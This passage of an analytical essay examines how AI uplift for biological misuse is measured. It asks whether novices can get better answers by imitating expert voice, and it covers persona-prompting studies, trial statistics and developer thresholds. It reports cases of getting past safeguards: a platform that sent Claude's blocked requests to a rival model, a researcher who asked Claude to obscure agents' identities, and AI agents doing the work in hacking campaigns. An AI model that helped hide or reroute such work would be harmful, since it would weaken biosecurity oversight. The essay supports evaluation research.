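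*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for this reason. It also recommends defining participants by their experience with AI as well as their expertise in the field. These definitions matter because "novice" and "expert" mean different things in different studies. A student in OpenAI's trial who had taken several biology courses but had less than two weeks of laboratory practice could have counted as a novice in the 2025 wet-lab trial. The biologists in Anthropic's catastrophe-planning trial had doctoral training but little experience with the problem they were given.

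The task also has to leave both groups room to improve. If experts nearly always succeed without help, researchers could measure how long they take, since a model may save time without changing the outcome. If novices almost never complete the task, researchers could give them credit for each stage they reach. Researchers should report success rates or scores for novices and experts, both with and without the model, so that readers can calculate the differences, ratios and odds ratios.

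Such a trial would have to be very large to detect a modest difference. In the invented example, experts gained 7 points more than novices. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −9 to +23 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the trial would need about 1,050 people in each group, or 4,200 in all. OpenAI had 25 people in each group, and Anthropic's groups ranged from six to twelve.

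Researchers can randomly assign access to a model but not expertise, so even a large and careful trial would compare experts and novices who also differ in age, confidence, work habits and familiarity with AI. The trial could show that experts gained more than novices under those conditions, but researchers would have to vary the questions separately to find out whether experts gained more because they asked better ones.

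No published wet-lab trial appears to have measured uplift in experts. The existing expert trials tested written plans and procedures, so they can't show how much models help people who already have hands-on laboratory skills. Experts could correctly carry out good advice that many novices would get wrong, which would raise their uplift, but they would also need less advice on routine work. Many novices in the 2025 trial managed cell culture with only the internet, so experts would probably have little room to improve their success rate on that task. But a trial could check whether models help experts finish it sooner, as they seem to have done for the novices.

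## Can a malicious novice get expert answers by writing like an expert?

Years of training make people better at laboratory work and also change how they write about it. The writing style is much easier to copy than the skill. If copying the style is enough to get an expert's answers, malicious novices can avoid the poor answers that novices receive in trials. Those poor answers would then lower measured uplift without reducing the real uplift to people who mean harm.

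That argument needs five premises:

1. Models give better answers to an expert voice, meaning vocabulary, style and self-description that lead a model to treat the user as an expert. This is the voice effect.
2. A motivated person finds out that the voice effect exists.
3. That person can produce an expert voice without the expertise.
4. An expert voice is enough to bring the answers up to the standard an expert would get. This holds only if content effects are small, because a change of voice adds no facts to the question.
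5. The person can act on the better answer, so use effects don't cancel the gain.

### Do models react to an expert voice?

Fuentes and Mueller found that signs of expertise measurably changed the internal activity of three small models. In two of them, naming a relevant job also shrank the differences that race, gender and income had made, so one claim about the user can outweigh other clues. In a separate task, the models judged job applicants. Shifting one model's activations along the direction from novice to expert raised the share of applicants it would hire from 50% to 75%, and shifting them toward novice cut the share to 25%.

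A single message may still reveal little about its writer. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) had GPT-4o guess how expert the sender of each exam question might be. It guessed five times per question, choosing one of five levels or "unknown". On one set of questions, agreement among its guesses scored 41, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On another set, it chose "unknown" 83% of the time. That was sensible because the questions had no real senders, but a short technical question from a real user can look much the same.

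Many novices also get expert-level replies without pretending to be experts. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, had GPT-4 Turbo rate 25,033 conversations that people held with Microsoft's Copilot in June 2024. Based on the users' messages, it rated 64% of users as novices and only 7% as proficient or expert, but it rated 77% of Copilot's replies as proficient or expert. In 57% of conversations, the replies seemed to be pitched at a higher level of expertise than the user had shown, and in only 4% at a lower one.

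These ratings measure the technical level of the replies, not their accuracy. The user ratings are also rough, because an expert who types a brief question may look like a novice. But the conversations are real, unlike the invented biographies in most voice experiments, and they show little sign that Copilot withheld expertise from beginners.

Writing like an expert therefore has a better-documented effect on the style of a model's answers than on their accuracy. Akpinar and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered biomedical questions about as well for beginners as for specialists. If that is typical of current models, a malicious novice has little to gain by posing as an expert.

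### Would a novice find out?

A novice doesn't see the answer an expert would have received. A refusal gives them an obvious reason to try something else, but a reply that omits a step looks complete. A novice could therefore spend months getting much worse answers because of the voice effect without suspecting it.

Training doesn't guarantee that people will use what they were taught, as the participants who never uploaded an image in the 2025 wet-lab trial showed.

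Still, prompting advice spreads whether or not it works. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) note in *Principled Personas* that users began telling models to act as experts shortly after ChatGPT's release, and cite a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended it. That advice is about the role the model plays, not how users describe themselves. But someone who spends weeks reading about a subject will probably gradually start writing like an expert anyway, because people pick up a field's vocabulary as they read. Someone who acts within a day or two may never think to write that way.

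### Which signs of expertise are hard to imitate?

A novice can easily copy an expert's vocabulary and claim an expert's profession. Cao and Huang point out that anyone can appear to be an expert by copying a jargon-filled question from the web.

A system called PASSING checks whether users are as expert as they seem by asking them about the topic, 1.2 times on average, before it answers. Without such questions, models identified the user's level of expertise about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five levels. With them, accuracy rose to 77–87% for users simulated by a language model and 56–77% for real people.

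The real people were acting, though, each with an assigned level of expertise and a list of the concepts that someone at that level would know. The system was therefore recognizing the level a person played, whatever that person really knew, so a novice with a good enough list might pass for an expert. But impostors don't know which questions will come up, and preparing for enough of them amounts to studying the subject.

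How people type is harder to control than what they type. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 40 students who asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5, and those who rated themselves higher typed technical terms faster and more evenly.

GPT-4.1 then estimated the ratings, given ten earlier examples from the same student. Always guessing "novice" would have been off by about 0.95 points on average, since just over half the questions came from self-described novices. GPT-4.1 was off by 0.49 points with only the text, and adding the typing data reduced this slightly, to 0.40.

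A question's wording can be misleading. A student with expertise in computer science asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two scheduling methods, and from the text alone, GPT-4.1 took the student for a novice who wanted an overview. Typing data corrected this error. In the opposite case, a chemistry beginner typed technical terms so fluently that the typing alone suggested proficiency, but the student had only asked for an explanation and had not applied the concepts.

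Typing is a noisy signal because tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can change it. The estimates also got worse when the ten examples came from other students. The students had no reason to deceive the system, and Park and colleagues wanted to give people answers they would like better, not to catch impostors. Average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the model was given the student's own rating.

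In text, the signs of expertise that are hard to fake are using terms correctly and answering unexpected questions sensibly. Both depend on knowing the subject, so they are more about content than style.

Some evidence of expertise lies outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that developers will need information about accounts and institutions to tell whether a biology user is legitimate. Anyone can claim to be a virologist, so confirmation from a laboratory, which few people can get, is stronger evidence.

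### Does telling a model to be an expert make it more accurate?

Researchers have rarely tested how a model's answers change when the same person writes like an expert. They have often tested a related technique, telling the model that it is an expert. These tests change the model's role and don't specify who the user is, so they are only indirect evidence about novices posing as experts. But they do show whether expert language can get a model to use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't.

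Writing like an expert generally changes the style of the answers more than their accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave six models expert role descriptions of different lengths. On MMLU, a broad academic test, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest.

The same roles often improved open-ended answers, which another model graded out of ten. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions, but fell by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to format and tone. In one example, an answer to a science question became better organized without adding any facts. In another, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when given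 the role of a math expert.

In models trained to reason at length, by contrast, almost any role improved reasoning, coding and science answers, and the matching expert role was little or no better than one chosen at random. The improvement seems to have come from the extra text rather than the expertise it described.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy separately from other qualities. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers out of five.

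| Role given to the model | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert in the field | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Specialist chosen to suit the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The specialist's answers seemed deeper but were harder to read and no more accurate. They did best when people wanted advice, while answers from the model with no role did best when people wanted a concept explained.

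Luz de Araujo and colleagues got a more favorable result when they tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks. An expert role improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. But the gains were unreliable. One model given a very narrow specialty did worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%. Irrelevant details, such as a name or favorite color, could lower accuracy by almost 30 points, and a more educated role did not consistently lead to higher accuracy than a less educated one.

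A user who writes like an expert might still get information that the model would otherwise withhold. A model may leave out facts to keep things simple when the user seems to be a child, or refuse to answer when the user seems to be an uneducated foreigner, even though it has the knowledge. Telling the model that it is an expert doesn't change who seems to be asking, but writing like an expert might. The role experiments are therefore good evidence that expert language doesn't add to a model's knowledge, but weak evidence about how much a model withholds.

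### The facts that an expert voice leaves out

Suppose the beginner with the dense loaf reads a few professional baking forums and rewrites his question in their vocabulary. The model may now reply as it would to a professional. But he still hasn't mentioned that his kitchen is at 16°C, because nothing he read made him think of it. He gets a more technical list of common mistakes, which may still leave out the cold kitchen.

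The main weakness of the argument for imitation is that writing an expert question largely means choosing the right facts, and an impostor doesn't know which ones to choose. Participants in the Oxford-led medical trial often left out facts that the model needed. Choosing the next question also takes knowledge. When a first attempt fails, an expert notices what is odd about the result and asks about it, but someone who can't see what is odd won't know what to ask, however well they imitate expert language.

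The difference this makes is easy to calculate in the invented trial where the model answered novices correctly 50% of the time and experts 80% of the time, and novices acted successfully on 40% of the correct answers. Let *v* be the share of the 30-point gap in answer quality that comes from voice. A novice with a perfect expert voice would succeed

0.4 × (50% + 30% × *v*) = 20% + 12% × *v*

of the time. If the whole gap came from voice, the impostor's success rate would rise from 20% to 32%, and a trial of ordinary novices would miss 12 points of uplift. If a quarter of the gap came from voice, the rate would rise only to 23%. The experiments so far don't give a value of *v* for dual-use biology, but the weak effect of voice on accuracy in later models suggests that it is well below 1.

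Sounding like an expert can also make an answer harder to use. Xiao and colleagues found that expert answers were less clear, and Cao and Huang found that people understood answers better when the model had judged their level correctly. In the calculation above, suppose that voice accounts for a quarter of the gap but the more technical answers reduce successful use from 40% to 35%. The impostor then succeeds 0.35 × 57.5% ≈ 20% of the time, which cancels the whole gain from sounding like an expert.

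The impostor can recover some of this by asking the model to explain its reply, but each such question reveals a little more about who is asking. Someone who can easily write one message like an expert would find it hard to keep doing so through weeks of confused follow-up questions.

### What time, outside help and better models change

Trials last hours, days or weeks, but a determined person can keep going for longer. Someone who works on a problem for a year will learn which details matter, often by leaving them out and failing. A beginner who bakes every weekend will eventually notice that his bread rises better in July. As people learn, the content effect and the voice effect both shrink, and they come to write like experts because they know more.

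Persistence has sometimes been enough for difficult technical work. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND commentary by Brent and McKelvey (2025), describes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Brent and McKelvey use the case to argue that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier. The case shows that one determined person succeeded, but not how many others tried and gave up. Chemical synthesis also doesn't involve keeping anything alive, as much biological work does.

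People can also get help with their questions. If a problem is common, a textbook or a trained acquaintance can supply a clear statement of it, like the ones novices had in the computer-based biology study. But a textbook won't describe the particular sample that failed in someone's own experiment.

The model itself can ask for missing details, which is different from asking about the user's expertise, as PASSING does. A model that learns the baker is a beginner can use plainer words, but it needs to know that his kitchen is cold to work out what went wrong. In Cao and Huang's tests with simulated users, asking about expertise left factual accuracy about the same or slightly lower. In their tests with real people, answers scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher for accuracy than those from a rival method that asked nothing, perhaps because the exchange also brought out useful facts. Hua and colleagues'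 medical cases showed that models don't yet reliably ask for missing details.

Models that ask users better questions, or that handle poor questions better, as 2026 models do, help every novice, including the honest ones in trials. Measured and real uplift then rise together, without novices having to imitate experts. Imitation matters most when a model gives people worse answers because of how they sound and doesn't try to find out what they need.

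Acting on the answer is also becoming easier for novices in some fields, because the model can do it for them. Anthropic concludes from its recent hacking cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In most of them, AI agents did much of the technical work while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Individuals ran campaigns that, in the company's judgment, would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. These cases were not a controlled comparison, and some of the hackers were experienced criminals. But a novice's lack of skill in using a good answer matters much less where a model can carry out its own advice, though in biology someone still has to do the laboratory work.

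### Five scientists and what limited their help

Anthropic describes five biology cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. These users were working scientists, so they had no need to imitate experts. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

In one case, Claude received a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic's safety classifier blocked the request, and the platform's developers arranged for a competitor's model to handle the requests that Claude refused.

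In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, so it ran on two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that they gave limited help, mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design.

Claude Opus 5 gave one user far more help. In about an hour, it drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, from the central hypothesis to the statistics. The other two researchers worked on animal venoms and on toxins, largely with medical aims. The toxin researcher also asked Claude to keep the agents' identity vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of their work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from acquiring known weapons that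 could cause a catastrophe.

The help the scientists got in these cases depended on which model they could reach and what its safeguards covered. They hid their location or relied on intermediaries, and Anthropic doesn't describe anyone getting better answers by sounding more expert. Their technical requests also show that expertise can work against the user, since classifiers are built to detect precise questions about dangerous viruses.

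The cases are weak evidence of a weapons threat, and Anthropic says they don't show that one is imminent. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz, who notes that all the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Koblentz adds that scientists might evade access controls to keep a weapons program secret, or because they want the best tools for their careers. An unnamed expert told Gounder that the cases could involve legitimate researchers trying to get the help their American and European colleagues already have.

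These examples also can't show that experts misuse models more than novices do, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity from accounts associated with adversarial state institutions, a method that would miss a novice working alone at home. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### A few experts or many novices?

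Some people who work on biological risk argue that novice trials test the wrong group, because people with some training can ask the right questions and judge the answers, and so will benefit from a more capable model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete a dangerous task, partly trained people may have had useful help for years. Past cases give this view some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and killed people with nerve gas, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefense researcher mailed the anthrax letters of 2001.

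The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would kill on a huge scale given the chance, the United States would have about 300 such people among its roughly 300 million novices and 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 people with biology doctorates.

Each side can be right about its own group, so the comparison depends on how much each group gains. The table uses invented gains and an estimate of the number of biology graduates based on 20 years of degrees at the 2022 rate.

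| Group | People | Willing to attack | Gain from a model (percentage points) | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 300 million | 300 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Biology graduates | 2.6 million | 2.6 | 10 | 0.26 |
| Biology doctorates | 200,000 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.06 |

Novices add slightly more successes than any other group, although their success rate rises by only a hundredth as much as the graduates'. If it rose by 0.01 points, they would add 0.03 successes, the fewest of any group. No trial of ordinary size could tell these two cases apart. If novices never succeed without a model and succeed 0.1% of the time with one, a trial would need about 1,600 people using the model to have an 80% chance of seeing even one success.

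The table also assumes that the same share of each group is willing to attack and that every successful attack does equal harm. Trained people might be less willing than others, or a grievance at work might make some of them more willing. Attacks by trained people would probably do more damage.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security specialists that the Institute for Security and Technology published in September 2026. Of these specialists, 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw AI's chief threat as lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. "Less skilled" covers a biology graduate as well as a novice, so the survey doesn't contradict the argument that partly trained people come first.

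### Four kinds of attacker

An **unskilled and impulsive** attacker gets answers at least as poor as a trial participant's, and probably worse. They have no time to learn what a good question contains, and they may state their purpose openly, which Anthropic treats as a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Poor answers reduce the help they really get, as well as the uplift that trials measure. The 2025 wet-lab trial probably overstates the help they would get, because its participants had eight weeks, some training and models without safety classifiers.

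An unskilled but persistent person could learn to write like an expert, though current evidence suggests this would improve the model's answers only slightly. Months of study and failure would improve them more, by teaching the person which facts to supply. A short trial therefore tends to understate what they could eventually do with a model, mostly because it ends before they have learned much. It may not understate their uplift by as much, since learning the subject would also help them do better without a model.

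The argument that degradation lowers only measured uplift is strongest for people who are partly trained. A biology graduate already has the vocabulary and knows many of the relevant facts, so they avoid most of what a novice loses by asking poor questions. They still have gaps that a model can fill, and may have the practical skills to use what it provides. Novices' results are a poor guide to how much a model would help graduates, and adding back the novices' losses wouldn't fix that, because graduates start from a higher level.

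Poor answers to novices give no protection against someone who already writes and thinks like an expert. A model may help an expert work faster or in a neighboring field, though the expert may be able to do harm without that help. How much a model adds depends on its capability, its safeguards and whether the developer knows who is using it.

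## What risk assessments can conclude, and which studies would tell more

A developer usually has to make one decision about releasing a model, although different attackers would gain very different amounts from it. Large developers base that decision on published safety frameworks, in which they promise extra protections once a model's dangerous capabilities reach a set threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have both defined a biological threshold by how much a model helps people with little training. Novice trials are the most direct evidence on whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

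### Which novice does the threshold describe?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two biological thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures the assistance against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches High. The upper threshold, Critical, covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

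In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set a similar lower threshold, for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain biological and other weapons of mass destruction and to deploy them. It gave an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of such a background. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February and changed its higher threshold, for novel weapons, in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, the earlier version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version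 covers models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon.

Neither of the lower thresholds specifies whether the novice is typical or unusually capable and persistent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI's stated reason for the threshold favors a low percentage, because OpenAI wants to prevent more frequent terrorism by people outside governments, and a few capable people could cause that even if nearly everyone else failed. Anthropic's mention of groups also goes beyond the typical novice, because a group can rely on its most capable member.

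### One trial under four readings

The table applies four possible readings of a novice threshold to the results of the 2025 wet-lab trial, to show how much the choice of reading matters. The trial's tasks were harmless and separate from one another, so no result could show that anyone was able to make a weapon.

| The model crosses the threshold if ... | Relevant result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
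| a typical novice can finish with its help | 5.2% of people with models completed the three core tasks | Not crossed |
| more novices can finish than before | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | No sign of it, but a doubling is possible |
| persistent novices do better | Among people who rarely missed a session, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with models and 62.5% without | Crossed for one task |
| novices get meaningful help, whether or not they finish | A larger share of the model group reached 21 of 22 steps | Probably crossed |

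A developer who chose how to interpret a threshold after seeing the results could report almost any conclusion. Whoever writes the threshold could prevent this by stating which people it covers, what share of them must succeed, and how much of that success must be due to the model.

No trial of this kind can establish the strictest reading. Even if none of the 77 people with models had succeeded, the researchers could have ruled out only true success rates above about 4%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 participants, all of whom would have to fail. A developer worried that one novice in ten thousand could succeed therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as how the most capable participants did and what the model can do on its own.

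Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while the control group in a trial normally uses today's internet. Suppose novices succeed 30% of the time with a model, 20% with today's internet and 15% with the tools of 2021. The uplift is 10 percentage points in the trial but 15 under OpenAI's definition.

### What can a developer conclude from a null result?

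A null result, meaning no statistically significant uplift, is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. The wet-lab trial's result makes a tripling of the odds of success unlikely, but the trial had little power to detect a doubling. The useful number for a release decision is the top of the confidence interval, which is the largest uplift consistent with the data.

Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial and wrote the essay on METR's website, reports that the wet-lab result surprised most of the specialists and expert forecasters who had predicted the outcome, and that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, since the high scores on written tests had led people to expect more uplift. The trial also gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do without a model, which had been a major point of disagreement.

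A null result is much weaker evidence that a model is incapable because, as Righetti stresses, a trial measures the model and its users' skill together. In a hypothetical example, one model gives novices a right answer 25% of the time, and they act on it successfully in 80% of those cases. A second model gives them a right answer 80% of the time, and they act on it successfully in 25% of those cases. Both trials find a success rate of 20%, so a developer who saw only that result would treat the two models alike. But if people learn to use right answers successfully 90% of the time, they will succeed 22.5% of the time with the first model and 72% with the second.

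A null result also becomes outdated quickly. Developers released four new frontier models while the wet-lab trial was running. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November 2026 model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding refusals, compared with 21.6% for experts. Novices who used mid-2025 models in the computer-based biology study scored 27.7% on the same test. Nobody knows how much of the newer model's advantage novices would gain by using it, but a 2025 trial can't set an upper limit on that gain.

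OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and added the matching safeguards as a precaution. In *ChatGPT agent*, published with the launch, the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, reported that both versions of GPT-6.2 are also rated High in biology. For models like these, a null result would matter mainly as an argument for relaxing safeguards, and a small trial with older models is a poor basis for that.

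### What about a positive result?

If novices do significantly better with a model than without it, the model can help people at their level despite their poor questions and mistakes. Researchers do not need to work out how much the voice effect lowered the participants' performance, because the participants improved anyway. A positive result is therefore easier to act on than a null one. It would justify stronger safeguards against misuse by people with similar skills, and would be a reason to test people with more training.

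Even when a trial shows uplift, real uplift may be smaller, because participants often have advantages that an attacker might lack, such as training in how to use models, a supplied laboratory or a version of the model without safety filters. Righetti's warning that trials may overestimate or underestimate real effects therefore applies to positive results too.

Small trials can also exaggerate the effects they find. In the hypothetical trial that compared 100 novices with a model and 100 without, the difference between success rates of 30% and 20% was not statistically significant, because a trial of that size needs a gap of about 12 points. If the true uplift is 10 points, every significant positive result from such a trial will overstate it.

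*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about cause and effect. If the model had no effect, a result that extreme would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. With 100 people per group, the gap would have to reach about 17 points to meet this threshold. The stricter standard reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a danger. If the true uplift is 10 points, the invented trial has a 38% chance of detecting it at the usual standard and a 12% chance at the stricter one.

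The stricter standard makes sense for a researcher who wants to claim that AI helps novices, but a developer would be wrong to treat failure to meet it as evidence of safety. The same guidelines emphasize the estimated effect size and its confidence interval, and they treat a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and model. A developer following them would report that a particular model gave a particular group of novices at most a stated amount of uplift on a particular task, and would then list the further evidence required for a broader claim.

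### Can developers count poor answers as a safeguard?

If a model gives novices bad advice about a dangerous task, some of them will fail because of it. People may be tempted to count this as protection, because a wrong answer not only withholds help but can also lead someone to spend weeks on an approach that won't work. In the wet-lab trial, 31 of the 60 people who requested cloning materials ended up with a plan that could not have worked.

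Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but misleading answers may deter people more than refusals do, because they can keep a determined person confident and busy instead of looking for another route. Refusals do seem to have done little in that study, where 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication that safeguards had been hard to overcome, though some may never have triggered one. But the study only compared people with and without models. It had no group given deliberately misleading answers, so the claim about deterrence is a hypothesis.

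A developer that deliberately misled people about dangerous topics could decide which topics to cover and test whether the policy worked. Answer degradation is accidental, so nobody has chosen which topics it affects. A model that gives a novice worse advice about viruses may also give him worse advice about his medication. Honest novices vastly outnumber malicious ones, so they would suffer nearly all of the harm.

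Degradation also does little to stop people with biological training, who know which facts to supply. Even a novice can compare several models' answers and notice that they disagree. The novice won't always know which answer to believe, but being able to compare them makes one model's error a less reliable barrier.

This protection can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, because developers want their models to understand badly written questions to make their products better. Given the improvement Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2026 models, a developer that had relied on its mid-2025 model's mistakes would probably have lost much of that protection already.

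OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model to be "robust and effective". Answer degradation meets neither condition, as far as anyone has shown.

In the invented trial, measured uplift was 10 points, and would have been 15 if the model had answered novices as well as it answers experts. The 10 points already include the effect of the poorer answers, so a developer that subtracted more for the model's weakness with novices would count that effect twice.

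### Replaying the questions novices asked

Researchers can't tell which attackers would avoid getting worse answers until they know how much of the drop in quality comes from how users write and how much from what they say. The easiest way to find out is to use conversations that novices have already had. The wet-lab trial alone recorded eight weeks of them, on harmless tasks.

Researchers would start with a random sample of questions from the logs and make four versions of each:

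1. the participant's own words
2. the same facts in an expert's style
3. the participant's style, with the missing facts added
4. an expert's style, with the missing facts added

They would send every version to the same model several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Experts who did not know which version produced an answer would then grade it for correctness and completeness.

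Suppose the results were as follows.

| | Novice's facts | Missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Novice's style | 50% correct | 70% correct |
| Expert's style | 54% correct | 80% correct |

Changing the style from a novice's to an expert's gains 4 points when the facts are missing and 10 when they are present. Adding the facts gains 20 points in a novice's style and 26 in an expert's. Style accounts for between 13% and 33% of the 30-point gap, depending on which change comes first. Testing only the version with an expert's style and no added facts would have suggested 13%, and a study that made both changes at once could not have separated the effect of style from that of the facts.

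A technical term introduced in the rewriting can carry information that the novice never gave, so independent readers should list the facts in both versions and confirm that they match. When researchers deliberately add facts, they should add only those the participant could have supplied that day, because any others would exaggerate the content effect. The beginner with the dense loaf, for example, could have reported a reading from a kitchen thermometer but not a laboratory analysis of his flour.

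Such a study could be quite precise because it compares versions of the same question. If the gain from rewriting varied between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, a study of 500 questions would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because many questions would come from the same people. The main expense would be expert graders.

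Replaying works best for the first question in a conversation. If a better question gets a different reply, the participant's logged follow-up may no longer make sense. Replaying also can't show what people would have done with better answers, which only a study with human participants can test. Someone who gets the right plan might still spoil the sample, or distrust the plan and change it.

### Experts who write like beginners

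Researchers could ask experts to sound like novices instead of making novices sound like experts. They would give experts a task and randomly assign half to write normally and half to write like beginners, with both groups free to supply whatever facts they liked. Because the experts know which details matter and can judge the replies, the difference between the groups would mostly be a voice effect. Unlike a replay, this study would measure that effect over a whole conversation.

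The experts might reveal their expertise even when they write in simple words. A virologist may ask exactly the right follow-up question, for example, and the model could respond to that. To check for this, the researchers could have judges read the conversations with the model's replies removed and guess which users were experts.

OpenAI has tried something close to this with GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's account of a pilot in which two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards. The experts wrote "minimal and open-ended prompts" to imitate an adversary who lacked specialized knowledge and was looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model was weak at coming up with creative or novel threats.

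The pilot is useful evidence about what short, vague requests get from the model. But such requests leave out facts as well as expert vocabulary, so the results mix the effects of voice and content. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a comparison in which the same experts asked as experts. The poor ideas may reflect the limits of the model or of the prompts.

### Giving novices better questions, training or partners

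Researchers could test whether better questions lead to more success by giving some novices a program that helps them write questions for the model. One group would use the model alone. A second would have a program that only rewrites their questions in an expert's style. A third would have a program that also asks for details, such as what they had done so far and what the result looked like. If the third group succeeded much more often than the second, facts missing from the questions would be the main problem.

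The assistant must know little about the subject, or it would give the participants expertise as well as better questions. A fixed set of general prompts would be safer than a second powerful model but would recover fewer of the missing facts.

A fourth group could receive a correct written plan at the start. Any failures in that group would come from how people used the plan, so the group's results would show how large the use effect is for good advice.

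Researchers could test whether people could do better with the same model if they had more training or a stronger incentive. The wet-lab trial trained everyone alike. A new study could randomly assign people to a short course or to several weeks of practice using models on unrelated problems, to show how much uplift a patient person could gain by learning to use models. Separately, it could pay some people a flat rate and others a large bonus for success, to show how much of the uplift depends on effort.

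The control group would need the same training and bonuses. A large bonus would also make people search the internet harder, so success could rise in both groups while uplift stayed the same.

The most direct way to estimate what novices could achieve is to pair each one with an operator who is very good at getting help from models but has no training in biology. The novice would do the laboratory work and the operator would write the questions. This would give an approximate upper bound on what better prompting could add for people without biological knowledge, though not a strict one, since operators and their tools will improve.

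Two people may do better than one whatever tools they use, so these pairs would need their own comparison group, in which each novice has an equally capable partner who can use only the internet. RAND's 2024 planning exercise had no such comparison for its best team.

### Why separating the effects takes so many people

Many of these designs ask whether one thing changes the effect of another, for example whether training increases the uplift from a model. Statisticians call this an interaction. Suppose a trial has *N* participants, half of them with a model, and σ² is the variance of their scores. The uplift is the difference between two averages, each based on *N*/2 people, so its variance is

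σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*.

Now divide the same people into four equal groups, with and without a model and with and without training. The interaction is the uplift among trained people minus the uplift among untrained people. It involves four averages, each based on *N*/4 people, so its variance is

4 × σ²/(*N*/4) = 16σ²/*N*.

The estimate of the interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of the uplift, so detecting an interaction as large as the uplift takes four times as many people, and detecting one half that size takes sixteen times as many.

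The numbers for the invented trial all give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 0.05 significance level.

| Question | People needed |
|---|---|
| Does a model raise success from 20% to 30%? | about 580 |
| Does training raise that uplift from 10 points to 20? | about 2,400 |
| Does training raise that uplift from 10 points to 15? | about 9,500 |
| Among people with a model, does a question assistant raise success from 30% to 35%? | about 2,750 |

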